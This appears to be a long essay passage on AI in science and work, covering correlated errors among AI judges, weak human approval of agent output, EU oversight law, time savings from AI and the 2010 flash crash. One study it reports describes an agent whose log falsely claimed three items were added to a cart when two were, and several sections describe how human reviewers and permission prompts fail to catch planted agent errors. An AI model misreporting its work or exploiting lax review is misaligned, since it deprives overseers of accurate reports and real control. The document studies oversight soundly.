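A journal could try to make up for one AI reviewer's mistakes by adding more AI reviewers, but they may all make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this with a panel of nine models and about 1,000 items. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their mistakes had been independent.

The study expresses this as the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

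n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth about 2.5, and no number of them would be worth more than 2.6. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 would help far more, since nine judges would then be worth five.

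Agreement among such a panel is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. All nine were right on 290 items, but they were all wrong on 15% of the items where they were either all right or all wrong. The items had answers to compare with and were much simpler than research papers, so the exact numbers may not apply to peer review, but the general problem probably does, because models learn from similar data.

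Human referees share blind spots too, as the BMJ trials found. The practical answer is to combine checks that fail for different reasons. Gusev and Bernal Neira used one company's models to check the work of another's, which they believe makes shared errors less common but doesn't eliminate them. A proof checker, a rerun of the experiment, or a person who knows the subject differs more from the model that did the work than a second language model does.

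### Correct results that nobody understands

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis raises a different worry because it is correct but nobody can yet explain it in full. Alpöge released no readable paper, and according to Torres the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with the help of three companies' AI systems. The guide still depends on thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove outright. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that extracting the proof's ideas will take years.

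This situation is new even compared with the Kepler conjecture, whose proof Hales could explain. Alpöge, an expert, guided Claude for months on the Riemann proof, but no single person could have read all 17 million lines.

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They described three illusions. Scientists may think they understand something deeply because an AI system predicts or explains it well. They may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. They may also treat AI as objective, although it reflects its data and the choices of the people who built it.

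The first illusion hardly applies to the Riemann hypothesis, since mathematicians say they don't understand the proof. It is more likely when an AI system gives a fluent explanation. An economist might be convinced by a clear account of why a training scheme raised wages in one city, but be unable to say whether the scheme would work in another. The second illusion could affect mathematics if researchers came to prefer problems that agents can solve and Lean can check. Messeri and Crockett base their argument on research into how people think and how science works, and didn't measure how often scientists who use AI have these illusions.

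On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed a declaration titled *A severe misalignment of AI in mathematics*. As quoted by Gusev and Bernal Neira, it calls AI companies' push to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark "detrimental to the science of mathematics, and to the mathematical community." The signatories asked mathematicians, companies and society to deal with this urgently. Two months later, the most famous problem in mathematics had a proof that began as Lean code without an explanation.

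Gusev and Bernal Neira share the concern that people can announce results before they have understood them, written them up carefully and credited earlier work. But they don't think using AI on famous problems is harmful in itself, and they point out that anyone with access to the models can do it. In response to the concern about losing understanding, they compare AI to chess programs, which people control without being able to follow their play.

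The comparison works well when people need only the result. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that always gives the right answer if a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis holds. Alpöge's proof covers the form the test needs. A programmer can now rely on the test without knowing anything about the proof, and can still decide whether to use it.

The comparison works less well when people have to decide what to ask. Chess has fixed rules that a child can learn, so anyone can tell whether a program has won. Mathematicians could judge the statement of the Riemann hypothesis because they had studied it for more than 160 years. If AI agents start to pose their own problems, in terms that take thousands of lines to define, people will need to understand the subject to tell whether a proved statement means anything. Lean can't make that judgment for them,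 and they could lose the understanding it requires even if every proof is correct.

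## When a person must approve an AI's work, how much does the person decide?

Often the person decides very little. In recent experiments, people who had to approve an AI system's work let through most of the errors researchers had planted in it, and many felt sure the work was right. They caught more errors if they knew the subject well and hadn't already approved dozens of items.

### Why people stop checking

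Psychologists knew about automation bias long before language models existed. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research and found that people miss problems the machine doesn't flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. For example, a pilot might overlook a fault because no alarm sounded, or shut down a healthy engine because of a false alarm.

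They also described complacency, in which people watch an automated system less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. A run of good outputs makes this worse, because each one makes the next check seem less worthwhile. If an AI agent makes one error in 50 results and each check takes ten minutes, a reviewer who checks everything spends more than eight hours per error. Skimming may then be a sensible use of time, but a reviewer who skims can't tell whether the error rate has risen from one in 50 to five in 50.

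Both experts and novices showed complacency and automation bias. Practice alone didn't cure complacency, and training and instructions didn't prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. A rule that tells reviewers to be careful or requires a second signature may therefore change little.

### Checking without finding the error

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 programmers who each used a coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the six, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic tests didn't catch. The participants knew that these tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden errors, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the error, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

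Nearly all of them had tried to check:

| What the participant did about the hidden error | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error without recognizing it | 5 |
| Recognized the error but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
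| Fixed it | 28 |

In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the error, but a participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. To think of that test, the participant had to work out what might be wrong. Some participants left that thinking to the agent too, by asking it to check its own code.

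An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a task with visibly failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from just six people. Participants also improved from 28% to 51% after seeing their results from the first three tasks, though practice may explain part of that.

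People who supervise agents often check the agent's account of its work instead of the work itself. In a user study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a participant believed an agent's log that said it had added three items to an online shopping cart, when the cart contained only two. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is a real safeguard only if that person can see independently what is happening in the loop. An author who relies on an agent's summary of an experiment it ran can miss errors in the same way as the participant.

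Even a reviewer who sees the error may not correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when correcting them took extra effort. In research, rejecting a result usually takes more effort than approving it because the reviewer has to explain what is wrong.

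Expertise only partly protects people from an AI's mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on judging tutoring, tutors gave the wrong answer 66% of the time when the AI's label was wrong, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online. Some would have been wrong anyway, but a group that saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer of these mistakes.

AI advice also seems to make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated this willingness, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy only partly restored it. Referees sometimes have to say that they don't know, as the referees of the Kepler proof did.

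### Time pressure and long queues

Few experiments vary how rushed reviewers are or how much they have to approve. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) varied time pressure in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. Half the images came with a time limit.

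The AI made the experts more accurate overall, but they abandoned a correct estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI at a rate of about 7%. Under time pressure, they relied more on the AI and made larger errors when they followed bad advice, but they didn't abandon correct estimates more often. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Each expert saw only 20 images, so the experiment can't show what happens when someone has hundreds of items to get through.

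Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people refuse dangerous commands from a coding agent. The agent, Claude Code, asks the user's permission before it runs commands in its manual mode. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use it and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

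An automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both the check and a person would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

The 5% figure is worrying even though the evidence has limits. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automated check. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. A full comparison would also count how many safe commands each method blocked, since a check that blocks every command would catch all the dangerous ones.

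In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This doesn't by itself show carelessness, because if 99% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users' 39% rejection rate for Claude's plans is more revealing. People know what they want from a project and can tell whether a plan fits, but they may not know what a particular command does.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a request to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine even though the approval prompt doesn't show what is in the file. The study examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for users to judge the request. A scientist who approves an agent's research plan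 may therefore have more control over the work than one who approves each of its 300 steps.

### Stepping back or looking away

Users who stop approving each step might still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

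Anthropic takes this as a sign that people change how they supervise. New users approve every action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so fewer interventions may have been necessary.

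The news site The Decoder was more skeptical, reporting that experienced users give the agent more freedom but "don't intervene much more often." They leave 91% of turns uninterrupted, and many interruptions have little to do with oversight. In Anthropic's sample, users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent or add context in only about 3% of turns.

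It's unclear from these records which reading is right, because they don't show how many errors users let through. Someone who interrupts once an hour at the right moment supervises better than someone who interrupts ten times because the agent is slow. Anthropic's later experiment suggests that people weren't catching much by approving each step, so they may lose little by giving it up, but that doesn't mean experienced users notice the errors that matter.

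Data from open-source software has the same weakness. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. They approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

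Yu and colleagues think reviewers probably got used to approving and looked less closely. They acknowledge that the agents may have improved instead, since all four main agents received updates that year. The drop in comments is consistent with either explanation, because reviewers who read as carefully as before would still approve better code more often and comment on it less.

### Would the AI do better alone?

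People who approve an AI's work might even make the final decision worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

Whether people and AI did better together depended on which was better alone. One research group had people classify pictures of birds with the help of an AI system. People alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. When the same group asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it. In more than 95%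 of the systems they examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a person does when approving an AI's work.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but they did 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the task, but this doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

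The update is itself an example of delegated research. AI agents found the papers, decided which qualified and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, and had an AI model from a different family review a larger sample.

Some of the loss may come from how researchers design these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) asks whether the loss depends on whether participants get feedback on their decisions. Someone who never finds out which decisions were wrong has little chance to learn when to overrule the AI.

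The experiments also measure only performance on a set task. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that people may reject a correct recommendation because they don't understand it, and says the goal shouldn't be to keep a human "ceremonially" in the loop. If an AI system judges proofs better than a referee does, letting the referee overrule it will probably make the journal less accurate. But an ethics board that refuses a study because its risks are unacceptable isn't trying to match a correct answer, so the case for a human decision there doesn't depend on people being more accurate than AI.

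### Who will be able to check?

People catch more errors in work they approve when they could have done it themselves. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants who rated themselves beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers fixed 39%, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern suggests that people learn to catch errors mainly by programming, and less by supervising agents.

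Lotz and Wenzel (2026) argue in *Research with AI Agents* that only people who can check a result can be responsible for it, and that someone who has never designed an analysis can't judge whether an agent is doing one correctly. If they are right, science needs a steady supply of people who have done the work themselves, and the theory of shrinking expertise predicts that science will lose that supply.

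Doctors may lose skill after using AI routinely. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centers introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

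The study was observational, so differences between the patients, or a heavier workload, could explain some of the drop. It also measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they noticed its mistakes. The two are probably related, since a doctor who searches less carefully would also miss more of the adenomas that the AI misses. But these were experienced doctors, and the study doesn't show whether a few weeks of practice without AI would restore their skill.

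How well people can check AI's work in the future depends more on whether beginners learn the skill at all. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized trial with 52 mostly junior programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the task only slightly faster, and that difference could have been due to chance.

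Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score better than those who had it write the code for them. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning to begin with. The trial shows that beginners can learn less from a task when AI does it for them. It covered a single short task, so it doesn't show whether they catch up over several years of training.

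### What European law asks of the approver

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Depending on the circumstances, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

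On paper this comes close to requiring an effective say, although Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak remedy if instructions don't prevent the bias, as Parasuraman and Manzey found. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and exam grading, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

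Article 14 will cover little of the research in question. The Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing on AI systems before they reach the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A general-purpose agent that a laboratory rents from an AI company wasn't built solely for research, so the first exemption probably doesn't apply. But the Act doesn't list searching for proofs or drafting papers as high-risk uses, so Article 14 doesn't require anyone to oversee that work either.

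The law is stricter once a result becomes a product. The duty wouldn't apply to a pathologist who used an AI system only to look for patterns in old tissue samples, but it generally would if a company then sold the system to hospitals for diagnosis.

### Can required approval make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't perform the oversight most of them require. The requirement then makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable, because a human is supposed to catch its mistakes. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee who approved the decision rather than on the officials who bought the system or the company that built it.

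The same argument applies to research. Suppose a funder lets an AI system rank 5,000 grant applications and gives a professor four hours to review and sign the list. That is less than three seconds per application. If applicants complain, the funder can answer that an expert approved every decision. Without the signature, the funder would have to defend the ranking system.

Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the decision. Anthropic followed part of this approach when it changed Claude Code. The company tested human approval, found that it caught few dangerous commands, and replaced it as the default. But Anthropic judged its own evidence, which falls well short of public review.

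One reply to Green is that approval does more than catch errors. An applicant whose proposal the system ranked last needs someone who can review the case and reverse the decision, and a legal duty helps ensure that such a person exists. That person has to consider only contested cases. If 50 of the 5,000 applicants appeal, the professor could spend nearly five minutes on each in the same afternoon, or an hour on each in a little over a week. Appeals are a good reason to keep human authority over the outcome, but they don't justify having the professor sign the full list.

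Institutions can also test whether their approvers are deciding anything. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject what the AI proposes. It also recommends inserting faulty proposals, with the resulting actions blocked, to see whether reviewers notice. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for using AI agents in drug development, also treats human review as a safeguard that needs testing. Approval times and rejection rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret, as the 97% approval rate in Claude Code shows. Planted errors are a much clearer test. If a laboratory's reviewers caught only one in seven, the laboratory would know not to rely on their approval.

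## Has automation speeded up decisions and daily life outside science?

Automation has made some decisions in stock markets and in the planning of air strikes too fast for people to consider one at a time, but it has changed ordinary working life much less. Most workers who use AI save at most a few hours a week, and they seem to spend much of the saved time on other work. People in finance gave up judging each trade but kept control of the rules that trades follow. Governments have published too little about their use of automation in war to show how much people decided.

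### Why saving time can leave people busier

The sociologist Hartmut Rosa, in *What Is Social Acceleration?*, starts from a puzzle. Machines that save time ought to leave people with more of it, yet people in modern societies complain that they have less. Faster technology can't explain this by itself, because someone who does the same things faster ends up with time to spare. People run short of time only if the amount they do grows faster than the speed at which they do it:

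time needed = amount to do / speed.

Suppose a clerk writes ten letters a day at 12 minutes each, which takes two hours. Email cuts the time to six minutes a message, but the clerk now sends 30 messages a day, which takes three hours. The backlog of unchecked research grows in the same way when the number of papers rises faster than the speed of checking them.

Rosa cites a 1975 study of how 2,406 Americans used their time. Dishwasher owners spent one minute more at home each day than non-owners, and owners of laundry machines spent four minutes more. Owners of vacuum cleaners spent one minute less. This is weak evidence about the machines' effects, since families with the most washing are the most likely to buy a washing machine. Cars are a better example. Car owners spend about as much time traveling as before, because they go farther or more often.

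Judy Wajcman, another sociologist, argues in *Pressed for Time* that people feel rushed because of priorities they set themselves, and that machines only help them set those priorities. For example, an email that arrives at nine in the evening is urgent only if somebody expects an answer before morning. According to a Times Higher Education review of the book, Wajcman also argues that people are not all equally pressed for time and that they have different relationships to the technology they blame.

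Rosa and Wajcman agree that faster machines don't force anyone to do more. But Rosa thinks that in modern societies as a whole, the amount people do tends to grow faster than the speed at which they do it, while Wajcman looks at who sets the expectations and who has to meet them. If Rosa is right, we should expect people almost everywhere to fill the time that AI saves, whereas on Wajcman's view, what happens to that time should depend on the workplace, especially on how much power workers have.

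### What workers do with the time AI saves

The best evidence on pay and hours comes from Denmark, where researchers linked workers' survey answers about AI to official records of their earnings. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots seemed likely to affect, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers. They invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and received about 25,000 complete responses each time, from 7,000 workplaces. They then compared changes in pay and hours since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 between chatbot users and similar non-users. If both groups' pay rose by 6%, for example, the estimated effect of chatbot use on pay would be zero.

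Users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working time, or about an hour in Denmark's standard 37-hour week. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that workers received only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain as higher earnings, so someone who became 3% more productive would get a raise of at most about 0.2%.

Their updated study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), follows the records to December 2024. It finds no effect on pay or recorded hours and rules out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or whose employers encouraged it.

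Most of the saved time went into more work. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 85% of users said they spent it on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. Chatbots also created extra work, including for 12% of users whose employers had done nothing to promote them. Of the new tasks that involved AI, 35% consisted of reviewing its output or making sure that people used it ethically and legally. Some people who didn't use AI also had extra work, such as teachers who had to work out whether pupils had written their own homework.

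The Danish records are also relevant to the worry that AI will cut off the supply of future experts. Humlum and Vestergaard found that employment of young workers had fallen in occupations exposed to AI in Denmark, as it had in the United States. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't, which is hard to explain if chatbots were replacing young workers.

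These results rely on employers' records, which probably miss much of the unpaid work that people do in the evening. The records also end before the coding agents of late 2025, which can do far more than the chatbots these workers had.

Korean workers seem to have kept more of the time for themselves. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers in May and June 2025 for the Bank of Korea. Those who had used AI in the previous week said it had cut their working time by 3.8% on average, but about half had saved little or nothing. The correlation between time saved and output was practically zero (0.008).

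Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as leisure on the job, for example by finishing a report early and not telling anyone. The share of work time that users spent this way rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. A 3.8% saving would usually be more than an hour, so leisure may account for only part of it. Still, the contrast with Denmark fits Wajcman's view better than Rosa's. Suh and Oh explain the choice of leisure by saying that many salaried workers have fixed amounts to produce, so they gain nothing by producing more.

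The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports results from a March 2026 survey. Among people who had used AI at work in the previous week, 25% said it saved them less than an hour, 31% said one to two hours, 15% said three to four hours, and 15% said more than four. Another 10% said it saved no time, and 3% said they needed extra time.

The newest survey shows that these savings are uneven. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults, including 20,275 workers, between June and August 2026. A third of the workers said that AI saved them at least an hour a week. Only 9% saved eight hours or more, the equivalent of at least a working day, but they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. The average worker's life has therefore changed little.

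### Are people working longer?

Studies disagree about whether AI lengthens working hours. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used an official American survey in which people record everything they did on one day. Their main sample has 124,385 people from 2004 to 2023 and excludes the technology sector. They measured each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents. After the release of ChatGPT, the working week in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure grew by 3.75 hours relative to that in an occupation at the 25th percentile.

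That is surprisingly large for ChatGPT's first year. If the share of people using AI was 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation, and only users' hours changed, each user would have had to work 12.5 extra hours a week to produce the difference. People in exposed occupations also don't necessarily use AI, and something else, such as changes in remote work after the pandemic, may have lengthened their week. Humlum and Vestergaard observed who used chatbots, so their finding of no change is more convincing, at least for recorded hours.

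The American data may be more reliable on where working hours grew than on how much they grew. Jiang and colleagues found that hours grew most where a few employers dominated local hiring, which left workers with little bargaining power, and where companies faced strong competition for customers. Workers who can't easily leave have less chance of turning a gain in productivity into time off. This again supports Wajcman, because the same technology went with different hours depending on whether workers could refuse longer ones.

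A field study shows how work can grow without anyone ordering it. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months of 2025 studying an American technology company with 200 employees. Ye watched people work, sat in on meetings and interviewed more than 40 employees. Ye told Laura Counts, who writes for the university's business school, that AI intensified work in three ways. People took on tasks that a colleague would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at times that used to be breaks, such as lunch or the evening. They also did several jobs at once, such as reviewing code in a meeting while agents ran in the background.

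Employees enjoyed this at the time but often felt stretched when they looked back. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, recognized the feeling and called AI's productivity boost "exhausting." Ye thinks the extra work can become permanent because managers come to expect it. Constant switching may also impair judgment and lead to more errors. That would matter for oversight, since someone supervising four agents during a meeting can give little attention to any of them. But the study had no comparison group, covered one company in an industry where enthusiasm for AI is unusually high, and didn't count errors.

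Larger surveys support the part about expectations. Lazer and colleagues asked workers whether their employer had expected more of them since AI became available. In workplaces where almost everyone used AI, 66% said yes, compared with 25% where only a few people did. Demanding employers may be quicker to push their staff to use AI, so the causation could run the other way. The sample also came from online panels rather than a random draw.

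The pressure seems to be worst for people who have AI but don't gain much from it. The Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* uses a national survey from December 2025 to estimate that 19% of workers who neither agreed nor disagreed that AI had made them more productive faced new and unmanageable expectations at work. The figure was 9% for those who strongly agreed and 2% for those who strongly disagreed. Employers who assume that AI saves everyone a lot of time will overload the many workers for whom it saves little.

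Software companies publish more dramatic numbers, which deserve less trust. *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that heavy AI users worked as much as 90 minutes longer a day, according to data from ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software. This may be because busy people use AI more. Another ActivTrak report, based on 163,638 employees, found that workdays had become shorter overall.

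It is harder to establish how long ordinary workers spend checking AI output. The Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* reports a survey of 6,000 workers by an institute that the AI company Glean sponsors. The workers said AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but that they spent more than six hours checking and correcting its output and rerunning prompts. Most AI users told the Census Bureau they saved far less time than that, so the six-hour figure may be too high as well.

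### Thirteen minutes on May 6, 2010

In financial markets, computers buy and sell in thousandths of a second, too fast for a person to consider any trade before it happens. Such trading went wrong in the American stock market on May 6, 2010. Staff of the two federal agencies that regulate US markets reconstructed the day from trading records in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

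The crash began in the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. A mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the stocks it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

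| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:30 p.m. | The Dow Jones index was already down about 2.5% on worries about European debt. Waiting orders to buy the E-Mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. |
| 2:32 | The fund company's program began to sell. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within moments, were among the first buyers. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The high-frequency traders started selling too. The E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes. |
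| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. The price fell another 1.7%, and waiting buy orders fell to about $58 million. |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed. The price steadied and then began to rise. |
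| 2:45 to 3:00 | Many firms' systems had paused or stopped offering to trade individual stocks. Some shares changed hands for a penny, others for $100,000. |
| About 3:00 | Most stocks were trading near their earlier prices again. |

The 9% rule created a feedback loop. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands in the previous minute, the program aimed to sell 900. If traders' computers then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 20,000, the program aimed to sell 1,800, even though no new buyers had arrived. Heavy trading usually means that a market can absorb a large sale, but here it was a sign that the market could not. The program finished in about 20 minutes. The same company had made a sale of this size before, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

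People disputed how much of the crash the sale caused. In 2015, American prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation the following year. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders hadn't changed their usual pattern of trading as prices fell. Their computers may therefore have been trading as usual in a market with too few other buyers.

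People made decisions on May 6, but mostly before or after the crash. Someone at the fund company chose a program with no lower limit on price. Staff at the futures exchange had earlier written the rule that stopped trading for five seconds. That evening, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades priced at least 60% away from 2:40 prices, which removed more than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds. An investor who had sold at a 50% loss got nothing back. The exchanges had set the 60% threshold after the crash, and regulators later required clearer rules about which trades would stand.

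### Stopping the machines

The five-second halt was far too short for anyone to think, but it worked because it gave other traders' computers time to place new buy orders, so the next sale had a buyer. People contributed by deciding long before that trading should stop when waiting orders ran so low that the next trades would move the price too far.

A second safeguard was not triggered that day. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges had adopted rules for closing the whole stock market after a severe fall. By 2010 the first threshold was a 10% drop in the Dow, and the index fell only about 9%. Even a 10% drop would not have stopped trading, because that threshold no longer applied after 2:30 in the afternoon.

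Regulators and exchanges then changed the rules. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading in all American stocks for 15 minutes, unless it comes near the end of the day. A 13% fall stops trading for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Trading stopped at the 7% threshold four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

Individual stocks also have price limits. For most large companies, trades can't be priced more than 5% above or below the average of the previous five minutes. If a stock has averaged $100, nobody can sell it for less than $95. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes, which is long enough for people to look for news and correct a faulty program. These limits made trades at a penny practically impossible for such stocks, without anyone having to approve each trade.

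A badly designed trading halt can make a panic worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The two thresholds were so close that investors who came back from the first halt had reason to sell before the second. On January 7, the rule's fourth day, the market closed after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators suspended the rule that day.

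Trading halts in the United States have also caused problems. On August 24, 2015, exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds. Traders found it hard to price a fund while some of the shares it held weren't trading, so the fund's price could drift away from the value of its holdings. The rules limited how far each stock could fall, but not the effect of halting hundreds of them at different times. Exchanges and regulators later revised how trading restarts after a halt.

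### Taking away the reward for speed

Trading halts deal with emergencies, but Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that ordinary trading also rewards speed for no good reason. Stock exchanges handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive, so if two traders react to the same news, the one who is a millionth of a second faster gets the whole trade.

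Suppose a dealer is offering to sell a share for $100.01 when public news raises its value to $101. The dealer tries to cancel the offer while nine other firms try to buy at the old price. If all ten are equally fast, the dealer sells at the old price nine times out of ten. Dealers protect themselves against these losses by charging everyone a little more, including ordinary investors.

Budish and colleagues measured such races between the E-Mini and a fund that follows the same index. The two should move together, so a trader can profit whenever one moves first. Between 2005 and 2011, competition cut the median duration of these chances from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the typical profit from each one hardly changed. One company spent about $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that shortened a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

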